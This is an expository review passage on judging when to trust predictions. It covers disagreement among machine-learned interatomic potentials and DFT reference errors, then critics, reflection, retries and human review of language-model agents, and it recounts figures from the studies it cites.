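Most potentials learn from density functional theory (DFT), a way of calculating a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. DFT replaces one part of the exact equations with an approximation called a functional, and PBE is a common choice. A potential trained on PBE calculations learns to imitate PBE, so its error against an experiment has two parts:

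potential − experiment = (potential − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

A new DFT calculation with the same functional can show how far a potential departs from that functional, but not how far the functional departs from experiment. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared the functional PBE and a potential trained on it with measurements of simple solids. For the bulk modulus, which is a solid's resistance to uniform squeezing, the typical error was 16.5 gigapascals (GPa) for PBE and 18.4 GPa for the potential, so most of the potential's error came from PBE. For the energy needed to separate a solid into single atoms, the potential's error was twice PBE's.

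DFT results also depend on who calculates them. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, matched identical crystals, mostly metals, across AFLOW, Alexandria and OQMD, three DFT databases that all use PBE. The typical difference in formation energy (the energy relative to the pure elements) was 6 to 8 meV per atom, and the average was 16 to 30 after excluding the few differences above 1,000. An earlier comparison they cite, which covered all kinds of compounds, found a gap of 105 meV per atom between AFLOW and the Materials Project. K₃OBr's "metastable" label depends on a difference of 1 meV per atom, so two careful DFT calculations could give it different labels.

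### Recounting the failures of three potentials

*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three potentials (CHGNet, TensorNet and MACE-MP) on 5,000 compositions. Basu and Chakraborty counted a failure whenever a potential predicted a force above 50 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). The forces from any two potentials were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.13. They describe the failures as largely disjoint. If so, a second potential would catch most of the first one's failures.

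Their own counts point the other way. The last two columns below follow from those counts and the earlier formula for false agreement.

| Pair | Failures of each | Shared failures | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorNet and MACE | 3,786 and 3,659 | 3,449 | 2,771 | 0.71 |
| CHGNet and MACE | 1,553 and 3,659 | 1,335 | 1,136 | 0.19 |

TensorNet and MACE have different pass/fail results on only 547 of the 5,000 compositions, and comparing them would expose 210 of MACE's 3,659 failures, or about 6%. MACE also fails on 86% of the compositions where CHGNet fails, but MACE fails so often that chance alone would produce an overlap of 73%. All three potentials fail together on at least 1,125 compositions, because TensorNet passes on at most 210 of the 1,335 where both CHGNet and MACE fail. Basu and Chakraborty point out that MACE fails on 2,324 compositions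 where CHGNet does not, but this mostly reflects MACE's much higher failure rate.

Uncorrelated forces are compatible with shared failures because a failure depends only on whether a force exceeds the limit, while a correlation depends heavily on the largest values. Here are hypothetical forces from two potentials, in eV/Å:

| Structure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential A | 20 | 20 | 120 | 600 |
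| Potential B | 20 | 20 | 600 | 120 |

Both potentials fail on structures 3 and 4 and pass the other two, so their failures coincide perfectly. But the correlation between their forces is 0.00, because their largest forces occur on different structures. In the audit, some of MACE's forces exceeded 1,000 eV/Å, which could lower the correlation in the same way. A low correlation also suggests that at least one potential is inaccurate, since the forces of two accurate potentials would both follow the true values and so be strongly correlated.

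It is much less clear that these failures are errors, because the structures were artificial probes. Basu and Chakraborty placed the atoms at positions derived from the golden ratio, in a cell of realistic volume, and the true forces in such arrangements can be enormous. When they ran DFT on 18 such structures, the largest force in each exceeded 50 eV/Å, so DFT itself fails the audit's rule on all 18. CHGNet passes 13, although its forces were too small by a median factor of about 12. They had picked these 18 from CHGNet's worst cases, so the pattern may not hold for all 5,000. Still, some of the large forces that TensorNet and MACE both predicted may have been correct. The recount rules out "largely disjoint", but it doesn't measure how often potentials share real errors.

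Passing the force test is also a poor indicator of whether a material is stable. In a separate set of 10,000 materials, DFT classed 57% as stable. Among those that both CHGNet and MACE passed, 54.5% were stable, a slightly lower share than in the full set.

The audit claims that CHGNet, used to screen for stable materials, misses 93% of them. Hart and Pursley applied the same definition of stable (within 25 meV per atom of the hull) to 1.4 million structures, mostly alloys. CHGNet found 84% of the stable ones, but only 31% of the structures it classified as stable were. The two studies used different materials, but the gap is large enough that the 93% miss rate shouldn't be taken as a general property of CHGNet.

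### The same recount for drug solubility

Basu and Chakraborty also compared two predictors of how well drug-like molecules dissolve in water, using 1,128 molecules with known solubilities. One was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) based on each molecule's structural fragments, and the other was a neural network based on its calculated properties. They again call the failures largely disjoint. Only the random forest failed on 334 molecules, only the neural network failed on 58, and both failed on 86.

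The neural network therefore failed on 144 molecules, and the random forest also failed on 86 (60%) of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 54 molecules. Flagging every molecule on which only one predictor failed would catch 58 of the neural network's 144 failures, but it would also flag 334 molecules that the neural network got right.

In a third comparison, two neural networks, DimeNet++ and SchNet, predicted a property of small molecules. DimeNet++ failed on every molecule that SchNet failed on, and on six more. This does not show disjoint blind spots, although Basu and Chakraborty count it as more evidence of them.

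### Eleven potentials as a warning

The best evidence that disagreement between potentials correlates with actual error comes from *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Universal potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, take too much computation to train many times, so the researchers combined eleven existing ones with different designs.

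Each potential predicts the force on every atom in a structure. For potential k, d_k is the distance between its force and the group's average force, on the atom where that distance is largest. The warning score is:

U = √(Σ w_k · d_k²)

The weights w_k add up to 1 and are larger for potentials with smaller known force errors. For three potentials with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV/Å and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, U is 0.22 eV/Å.

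On more than a million structures with DFT forces, U had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the actual force error. Liu and colleagues had used these same structures to choose the number of potentials, so their tests on other DFT collections are fairer. In those tests, the correlation was 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for other inorganic compounds and 0.82 for a mixed group. They suggest trusting predictions with U below 1 eV/Å, a cutoff that kept the typical force error at or below about 0.1 eV/Å in most collections.

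One of the potentials, Orb, estimates its own confidence, and this ranked the errors equally well (0.87). With U, however, the typical force error stayed below 0.06 eV/Å for the safest 80% of structures, compared with the safest 40% with Orb's confidence. Better predictions may explain part of this gain, because Liu and colleagues scored the ensemble's average prediction when testing U and Orb's own prediction when testing its confidence. The average was no more accurate than the best single potential, so they used the best one for predictions and the ensemble only for warnings.

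Carbon was the clearest exception. Removing the structures with the highest U did not reliably remove the errors, perhaps because carbon atoms can bond in many ways.

The score would also be of limited use for K₃OBr. The correlation covers errors from about 0.001 to 100 eV/Å, so much of it reflects the difference between ordinary and extreme structures. At a given U, the actual error can vary by nearly a factor of ten. U also does not account for energies. A force is the slope of the energy, so two potentials whose energies differ by a constant 50 meV per atom predict identical forces. An agent that needs the hull energy has to compare the energies directly.

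### When potentials agree and the database doesn't

Hart and Pursley looked for structures on which eight potentials agreed closely but AFLOW's energy differed from theirs by more than 300 meV per atom. After correcting for constant offsets between elements, they found 10,861 such structures among 1.42 million. Alexandria had the same crystal for 3,794 of them. Its data supported the potentials in 3,151 cases (83%) and AFLOW in the other 643.

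Some of the potentials were trained on data from Alexandria, which could have biased the result. But when Hart and Pursley repeated the test with six older potentials, only one of which was trained on any Alexandria data, the share was still 80%. So close agreement between potentials is good evidence against a single database entry that differs greatly from all their predictions.

The 643 cases are false agreements with large errors. Of these, 68% contain a heavier transition metal from a group that includes platinum and iridium, compared with 28% of the cases in which the potentials were right. AFLOW and Alexandria share about 448,000 of the structures the potentials scored, so false agreements this large occur in roughly 1.4 of every 1,000. But this test can't detect shared errors smaller than 300 meV per atom, and much smaller errors would change the label of K₃OBr.

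Potentials can share an error because they were trained on the same data, because the theory behind that data is wrong, or because the material lies outside the range used for training or testing. Each cause needs a different kind of independent check.

### The same training data

Several studies have found that universal potentials underestimate how stiff materials are. Hart and Pursley measured this with the shear modulus, a material's resistance to a change of shape. They excluded compounds for which AFLOW had used a different version of DFT from the one used to generate the potentials' training data, which left about 795. For these, CHGNet predicted 0.48 times AFLOW's value, M3GNet 0.71 times and SevenNet-0 0.73 times. Each potential's factor was roughly the same for soft and stiff materials.

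If AFLOW's value for a material is 100 GPa, M3GNet would give about 71 and SevenNet-0 about 73. They would differ by only 2 GPa, but both would be nearly 30 GPa too low. Comparing them with a newer potential would reveal the error, because MACE-MPA, GRACE-2L, Orb-v3 and UMA all came within 3% of AFLOW. Differences in training data probably explain part of this gap. CHGNet and SevenNet-0 were trained only on a collection drawn from the Materials Project, whereas MACE-MPA was also trained on part of Alexandria. The potentials also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

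Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *MLIP Detective*, built a system of LLM agents that looks for faults in a machine-learned interatomic potential by comparing it with three others and checking whether its results make physical sense. The agents found that one potential, MACE-MPA-0, gave an oxygen atom resting on a nickel surface an energy 3.09 eV higher than the same atom and surface far apart, which would make the bond unfavourable.

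The agents then tested all 112 combinations of 14 metals with 8 atoms or molecules. The anomaly appeared in 27 of the 40 combinations for which the Materials Project adds a correction, known as Hubbard U, to its PBE calculations, and in none of the other 72. The 40 corrected combinations pair certain metals with oxygen or fluorine. A potential trained on both corrected and uncorrected energies is fitted to two scales that don't match.

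Another potential, SevenNet-Omni, lets users choose which training collection its predictions follow. Switching from a collection of plain PBE energies to the mixed one raised the predicted energy by 4.8 eV on average in the 40 affected combinations and changed it by only 0.02 eV in the rest. The network was the same, so the labels are the likely cause. A committee of potentials trained only on the mixed labels might have agreed on the wrong energies. Okuno and colleagues ran no new DFT calculations for this case because earlier studies had already documented the problem. They can't rule out that the LLM had read about it in training.

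### The same reference theory

Ten potentials that imitated PBE perfectly would agree with each other exactly and would all have PBE's errors. To make such errors visible, Kellner and colleagues trained five potentials of the same design on five versions of DFT: PBE, two variants of it, and a newer functional with and without a correction for weak long-range attraction. Each prediction is a weighted average of the five:

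y = Σ w_i · y_i, with Σ w_i = 1

The method fits a bell-shaped distribution of weights instead of a single set, so that the spread of the resulting predictions matches the errors against measurements on 222 molecules and 44 solids, excluding some outliers. This spread is then used to estimate the error against experiments.

The ensemble was tested on 21 liquids, mostly molten metals, although it had been calibrated only on single molecules and solids. The estimated uncertainty in density rose with the actual error, including for liquids where the prediction was off by 10% or more. Calibration did not reduce accuracy. The ensemble's typical density error was 0.44 grams per cubic centimetre, the same as for the best of the five potentials, compared with 0.56 for the PBE potential and 0.80 for the worst. These figures exclude arsenic because the liquid flew apart in simulations with three of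 the five potentials.

The ensemble can still miss an error that all five potentials share, because changing the weights has no effect when all five predict the same value. For example, all five consider only neighbours within 4.5 ångströms, which is too short a range to hold solid noble gases together. Kellner and colleagues removed those solids from the calibration data. For the energy needed to pull solids apart, the ensemble's smallest error estimates were also too low by about a factor of two.

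Measurements can be wrong too. The ensemble looked overconfident about the structure of liquid scandium, vanadium and table salt when compared with measurements, but researchers have published doubts about those measurements.

### Outside the range of training and testing

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used four methods to build ensembles of 100 networks with the same design. The dataset contained 4,788 carbon structures, mostly snapshots of graphene, graphite and diamond in thermal motion, and a tenth were held back for testing. They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10%. As the networks' errors grew, their disagreement often levelled off or even shrank.

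Diamond was the worst case. Most of the DFT energies were more than one standard deviation from the average prediction, and the predicted energy levelled off as the crystal stretched instead of rising. The training set contained 759 diamond structures, but their atomic surroundings barely overlapped with those in the perfect crystals. Finding a material's name in a training set is therefore weak evidence that a potential has learned the structure an agent asks about.

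Ensembles can also be overconfident within the training range if no setting of the model fits all the data. Suppose a model can only output a constant, and half of its 10,000 training values are 0 and half are 10. Its best answer is 5, and refitting it on random resamples of the data would move that answer by only about 0.05, but every prediction would be wrong by about 5. More data would make the refits agree more closely without reducing the error.

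Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) that this is the main source of error in many potentials. For each training example, their method finds the model settings that reproduce that example exactly while fitting the rest as well as possible, then uses the range of these settings to set error bounds. In the constant model, the settings would run from 0 to 10, which covers the true values. For tungsten, the bounds contained the DFT answer in every case they tested. The bounds don't account for DFT's own error.

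The tests researchers use to choose a potential can also have gaps. One widely used benchmark scores how strongly a molecule binds to a metal surface at its resting position. For carbon monoxide on copper, MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured value to within 0.04 eV. An early version of Okuno and colleagues' system also examined the molecule's path off the surface, which the benchmark doesn't cover. MACE-MPA-0 predicted an energy barrier of 0.21 eV on that path, compared with 0.02 eV from DFT.

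Disagreement exposed this error because none of the three comparison potentials had a barrier. Okuno and colleagues later tried two other potentials, UMA and MatterSim, which had small barriers of 0.06 and 0.05 eV. Using those two for the comparison instead would have given a weaker warning.

### Whether better warnings led to better choices

A warning is useful only if it improves a decision. *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) tested this on a common screening task, in which a potential ranks candidate crystals made of the same elements and DFT is then run on the best-ranked ones. The score is the share of DFT calculations saved while finding 90% or 95% of the promising candidates (those within 25 meV per atom of the hull). On 1,147 structures from 15 sets of elements, the best single potential saved 44.5% of the calculations at the 90% target and 29.9%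 at the 95% target.

They then added several kinds of reliability information. A minus sign in the last column means the addition used more DFT than it saved.

| Addition | Success at its own task | Change in DFT saved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the energies, using ten DFT results per set of elements | 3.2 to 3.5 points more pairs in the right order | −2.2 to −3.3 at the 95% target |
| Check each potential's ranking, using ten DFT results per set | Found about 85% of unreliable cases, with 1% false alarms | −3.3 to −4.1 at the 90% target |
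| Make such a check only where three potentials disagree | Disagreement had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.28 with the possible gain | −0.04 at the 95% target, −0.69 at the 90% target |

The correction row covers MACE-MP and Orb V3, and excludes the computation needed for the ten DFT results. The correction mostly helped with comparisons between different sets of elements, which this screening task doesn't involve. Checking the rankings took ten calculations for every set of elements, but only one of the 15 sets had an unreliable potential. At the 95% target, the check reduced the average number of DFT calculations for two of the three potentials, but this reduction disappeared when Sevi and Laulainen required the policy to reach the target in at least 95% of repeated trials.

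They also tested a score for how unfamiliar a structure is. It separated two collections of materials almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but its correlation with the size of the error was only −0.10 to 0.32.

The test of disagreement used 250 other sets of elements. Disagreement indicated where a different potential might do better, but switching offered no gain for most sets. The 95% interval for the effect at the higher target runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.5, so a small benefit remains possible.

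Ranking candidates by predicted energy above the hull instead of formation energy was a much simpler change and worked better. At the 95% target, it saved another 15 percentage points of DFT calculations for MACE-MP and 19 for CHGNet. Under the original ranking, even always choosing the best potential for each set of elements would have gained only 2.9 points. These are all retrospective calculations on materials that already had DFT results.

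Basu and Chakraborty report a more favourable result from a simulated search for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. CHGNet alone found 244 of 488 stable candidates. Using both CHGNet and MACE, plus 130 DFT calculations on the materials their risk model ranked most likely to fail, raised this to 306. But 130 calculations on randomly chosen materials raised it to 296, so the choice of which materials to check accounted for only 10 of the 62 extra candidates.

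Liu and colleagues had more success using disagreement to decide which structures need a DFT calculation when training a small, fast potential for one material. They kept the best universal potential's predictions for structures where the eleven potentials agreed and ran DFT for the rest. For tungsten, this gave about the same accuracy as full DFT training with 4% of the DFT calculations. Disagreement may be better suited to this than to screening because it only has to keep large errors out of the training data, whereas screening requires ranking candidates that can be a few meV apart.

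## Trials of acting on a warning

In materials screening, accurate warnings often saved no calculations, and warnings about a running agent can be just as hard to use. Telling bad runs from good ones is enough to predict a failure, but preventing it also requires a response that repairs the bad runs without damaging the good ones.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to read each step of a run and estimate the chance that the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. Whenever the estimate exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a message warning that the action might lead to failure. The software could interrupt a run up to three times.

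The table gives success rates for three agents. The range covers four versions of the critic system, each pairing one of the two kinds of interruption with either adjusted or unadjusted probabilities. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants, such as web research.

| Agent | HotpotQA: alone, with critic | GAIA: alone, with critic | ALFWorld: alone, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57%, 50–55% | 19%, 9–15% | 5.8%, 6.9–8.6% |
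| GLM-4.7 | 70%, 67–70% | 34%, 23–31% | 14.7%, 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64%, 35–39% | 47%, 12–17% | 16.1%, 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never improved the results on HotpotQA or GAIA. The paper's headline loss of 26 percentage points is for MiniMax on HotpotQA, and some versions did worse. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent still failed more than 90% of the time.

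A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 for single steps can still interrupt many good runs, because one false alarm anywhere in a run is enough. In one round of 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen alone succeeded on 58, yet the critic interrupted 78 runs three times each. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen could do alone. The interruptions rescued seven tasks and spoiled 11. In another comparison, Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% when the software interrupted equally often at random, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

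In every spoiled run, the agent working alone had succeeded within its first two steps. Qwen had the answer immediately when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, Qwen started searching, and after two more interruptions it ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend not interrupting the agent in its first two steps, though whether this helps probably depends on the task. When they allowed interruptions only later in the run, Qwen lost less on HotpotQA, but its gain on ALFWorld disappeared.

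### The break-even point

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an agent would succeed in 70 of 100 runs without help. A critic flags and interrupts 80% of the runs that would have failed and 20% of the runs that would have succeeded, or 24 and 14 runs. Interruption rescues 25% of those 24 runs and spoils 50% of those 14. The agent gains six successes and loses seven, which leaves it with 69.

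Let r be the share of failing runs that the system rescues, here 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Let d be the share of good runs that it spoils, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, then:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is zero when p = d/(r + d), which is one third in this example.

| Failure rate without the critic | Runs rescued per 100 | Runs spoiled per 100 | Net change |
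|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| 30% | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 33.3% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1 | +17 |

The same critic raises the success rate of an agent that often fails but lowers that of an agent that usually succeeds. If the agent fails on 30% of runs, the critic would gain as many successes as it lost if its false-alarm rate fell from 20% to about 17%. Even a perfect critic would add only 7.5 successes per 100 runs, because three quarters of the interruptions in failing runs would not rescue them. Vasudev and colleagues found a similarly low limit on HotpotQA, where interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have gained four to eight points.

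The paper recommends estimating p, r and d in advance by running about 50 tasks with and without the critic. In its ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed on 89% of tasks (p), r was about 12% and d was about 56%. These values of r and d put the break-even failure rate at 82%. Because Qwen's failure rate was higher than that, the paper predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks produced one.

The pilot's evidence for a gain was weak, though. Its percentages fit 16 rescued and nine spoiled runs out of 150, a difference that chance could easily produce. A pilot of this size is much better at detecting a large loss, such as one of 26 points, which would mean 13 more tasks spoiled than rescued out of 50.

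A pilot should also include a second set of runs without the critic, because agents vary from run to run. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised Qwen's success on HotpotQA from 57% to 68%, so some of the "rescued" and "spoiled" tasks would have changed outcome even without the critic.

### Trying again with better information

Interrupting an agent is only one possible response to a warning.

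| Response | What it can add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Another attempt, plus any error message | Repeating the mistake or losing a right answer |
| Reflect | More reasoning about the same evidence | Confirming the mistake or abandoning a right answer |
| Call another tool | New evidence, if the tool has a different source | Both tools share the error |
| Abstain | Nothing, but a wrong answer does not reach the user | Withholding right answers too |
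| Ask a person | Knowledge or evidence the agent lacks | The person is wrong too, or defers to the agent |

Retrying works best when the agent is told exactly what was wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that met strict rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a deterministic validator listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B in only 17.4%.

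Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B reached 76%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached only 56%. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. Failing models often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and were much less likely to succeed after doing so. A repeated output is therefore a good reason to stop retrying and do something else.

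These results are about form, because the same rules produced the feedback and defined success. A validator can't give such exact feedback on a fact it can't compute. Another tool may supply the missing evidence, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that corrections based on outside resources were more stable than those based on the model's own reasoning. But a second source helps only if it is reliable, and the follow-up searches in the experiments with corrupted tools were not.

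### Reflection in 2023 and since

Early tests of reflection without outside feedback were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

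Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had reported gains. Huang and colleagues point out that these studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change a correct answer. This amounts to setting d to zero. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't decide when to stop in this way.

Newer models seem to do less damage when they review their work, but they still seldom find an error. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on mathematics problems. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by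 1.4 to 3.5 points. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can sometimes recover after researchers plant errors in their reasoning.

Reflection helps much more when the model can easily check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) using SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Reflection raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice questions from the BBEH reasoning benchmark, the five models' changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of six. Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers there from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

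Haiku also did worse on a word game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. A model that almost always changes its answer is probably treating the request to reflect as a sign that it made a mistake.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare reflection with asking the model several times and taking a majority vote, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had made such a comparison for debates between copies of a model. With nine responses each, majority voting got 88.2% of the mathematics problems right and debate got 83.0%.

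### Reflecting only when confidence is low

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reflects only when it reports low confidence. Before each action, the agent states its confidence and what it is unsure about. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent generates three alternatives that address the doubt and can refine each up to three times. It then takes the action with the highest combined confidence. The agent also keeps its earlier doubts in its context.

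On 140 ALFWorld tasks, this raised the success rate from 63.6% for a plain ReAct agent to 74.3%. An agent that rechecked every step reached 66.4%, and one that took the majority of six samples at each step reached 69.5%. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate rose from 29.3% to 42.9%.

The system completed 20 of the 51 ALFWorld tasks that the plain agent had failed, and failed five of the 89 that the plain agent had completed. These are 14.3% and 3.6% of all 140 tasks, although the paper's main text describes the percentages as shares of the plain agent's failures and successes. In one of the five new failures, the agent correctly identified a pen, then began to wonder if it was a pencil and went to search a drawer.

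The break-even formula makes these results comparable with the earlier ones. The rates in the table come from each study's counts and percentages.

| Response and task | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic interrupts Qwen-3-8B, HotpotQA | 17% | 19% | 53% | 42% |
| Critic interrupts Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld pilot | 12% | 56% | 82% | 89% |
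| Claude Haiku 4.5 reflects, SAT | 74% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reflects, BBEH multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 66% | 65% |
| Agent reflects when unsure, ALFWorld | 39% | 6% | 13% | 36% |

The two ALFWorld rows show that r and d can't be carried over from one agent to another, even on the same benchmark. They don't prove that reflection is better than interruption, because they come from very different agents.

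It is also unclear how much the confidence trigger contributed. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent reflected on more than three quarters of its steps, so the trigger wasn't very selective. Zhang and colleagues didn't test reflection on an equal number of randomly chosen steps. Much of the gain could therefore come from sampling several alternatives.

Confident mistakes never trigger a reflection, and reflection can also make an agent confident in a mistake. In failed runs, the agent's confidence often rose more after reflection (for example, from 0.5 to 0.9) than in successful ones, because the agent had found a plausible justification for a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore poor evidence that the agent has fixed the problem.

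### Which market questions to hand over

If the agent can't resolve its own doubt, it can pass the case to a person. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, examined how to choose those cases. Prediction markets pay out according to whether an event happened, so someone has to settle each question. Kota had DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables) settle 1,189 yes/no questions from the exchange Kalshi, and gave them all the same search results for each question. The majority answer was right on 82.9% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 82.4%.

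All three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.3% of them. They disagreed on the other 211, where the majority was right 57.8% of the time. Kota also averaged the models' stated confidence and divided the questions at the median, 0.91. The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Questions to hand over | Number | Errors among them | Error rate among the rest |
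|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 203 | 17.1% |
| Split votes | 211 | 89 of 203 | 11.7% |
| Low average confidence | 580 | 171 of 203 | 5.3% |
| Either | 626 | 191 of 203 | 2.1% |

Kota calls agreement the strongest single predictor of accuracy. The error rate was highest when the models disagreed, but they were unanimous in 114 of the 203 errors, so disagreement alone would have missed more than half. Low confidence flagged 102 of those 114. Stated confidence was far more useful here than in Mehta's tests on HotpotQA, perhaps partly because Kota averaged it over three models. Using both signals meant handing over more than half the questions, and only 12 of the remaining 563 answers were wrong.

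Kota's examples of unanimous errors suggest that adding more models would not have helped much. One question was whether Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another was whether a US budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A reviewer who sees only those search results could easily make the first mistake too.

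Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider, and accuracy was only 76.1%, a drop of nearly seven points. The models changed just 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers is too small to explain the drop, so most of it must already have been present in the first-round answers. A difference in prompts is one possible cause. The counts therefore don't support the paper's explanation that persuasive wrong arguments lowered accuracy.

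### Whether reviewers fix the errors

Kota analysed the hand-over rules after the fact, and no person reviewed the 626 questions. The models' majority answer was right on 435 of them (69.5%). Replacing the models' answers with human decisions would therefore help only if reviewers were right more than 69.5% of the time. On the split votes alone, they would have to be right more than 57.8% of the time.

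*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying business agents, points out that a deferral rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. Many studies assume an outcome for these cases instead of measuring it. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that refers 1,385 of about 5,000 cases to a reviewer. It assumes, without testing, that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors in the referred cases, or about 603 errors. This implies that about 860 of the referred predictions were wrong and 525 were right. The estimate doesn't account for reviewers changing any of the 525 right predictions to wrong ones.

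*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and is repeated with rates of 60% and 100%. When AI was combined with ordinary review, failing to correct a flagged error did more harm than failing to flag it, because flagged cases received no further review, while ordinary review could still catch errors in unflagged cases. If reviewers are unreliable, flagged cases should therefore stay eligible for other checks.

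In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Showing another group the message "the model defers to you" instead of those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy.

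Clinicians who saw the message also withheld needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had not used AI in practice before. Perhaps they took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The result contradicts the common assumption that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. It occurred even though the warning was nearly ideal, since the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and the system hid every wrong one and few right ones.

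Giving reviewers evidence may work better than telling them the system is unsure. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling made when the defendant doesn't respond. An assistant that provided citations raised their accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points over 204 cases. In cases they should have rejected outright, their accuracy in rejecting invalid claims rose by nine points. The comparison covers assisted review in general, so it doesn't give the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected.
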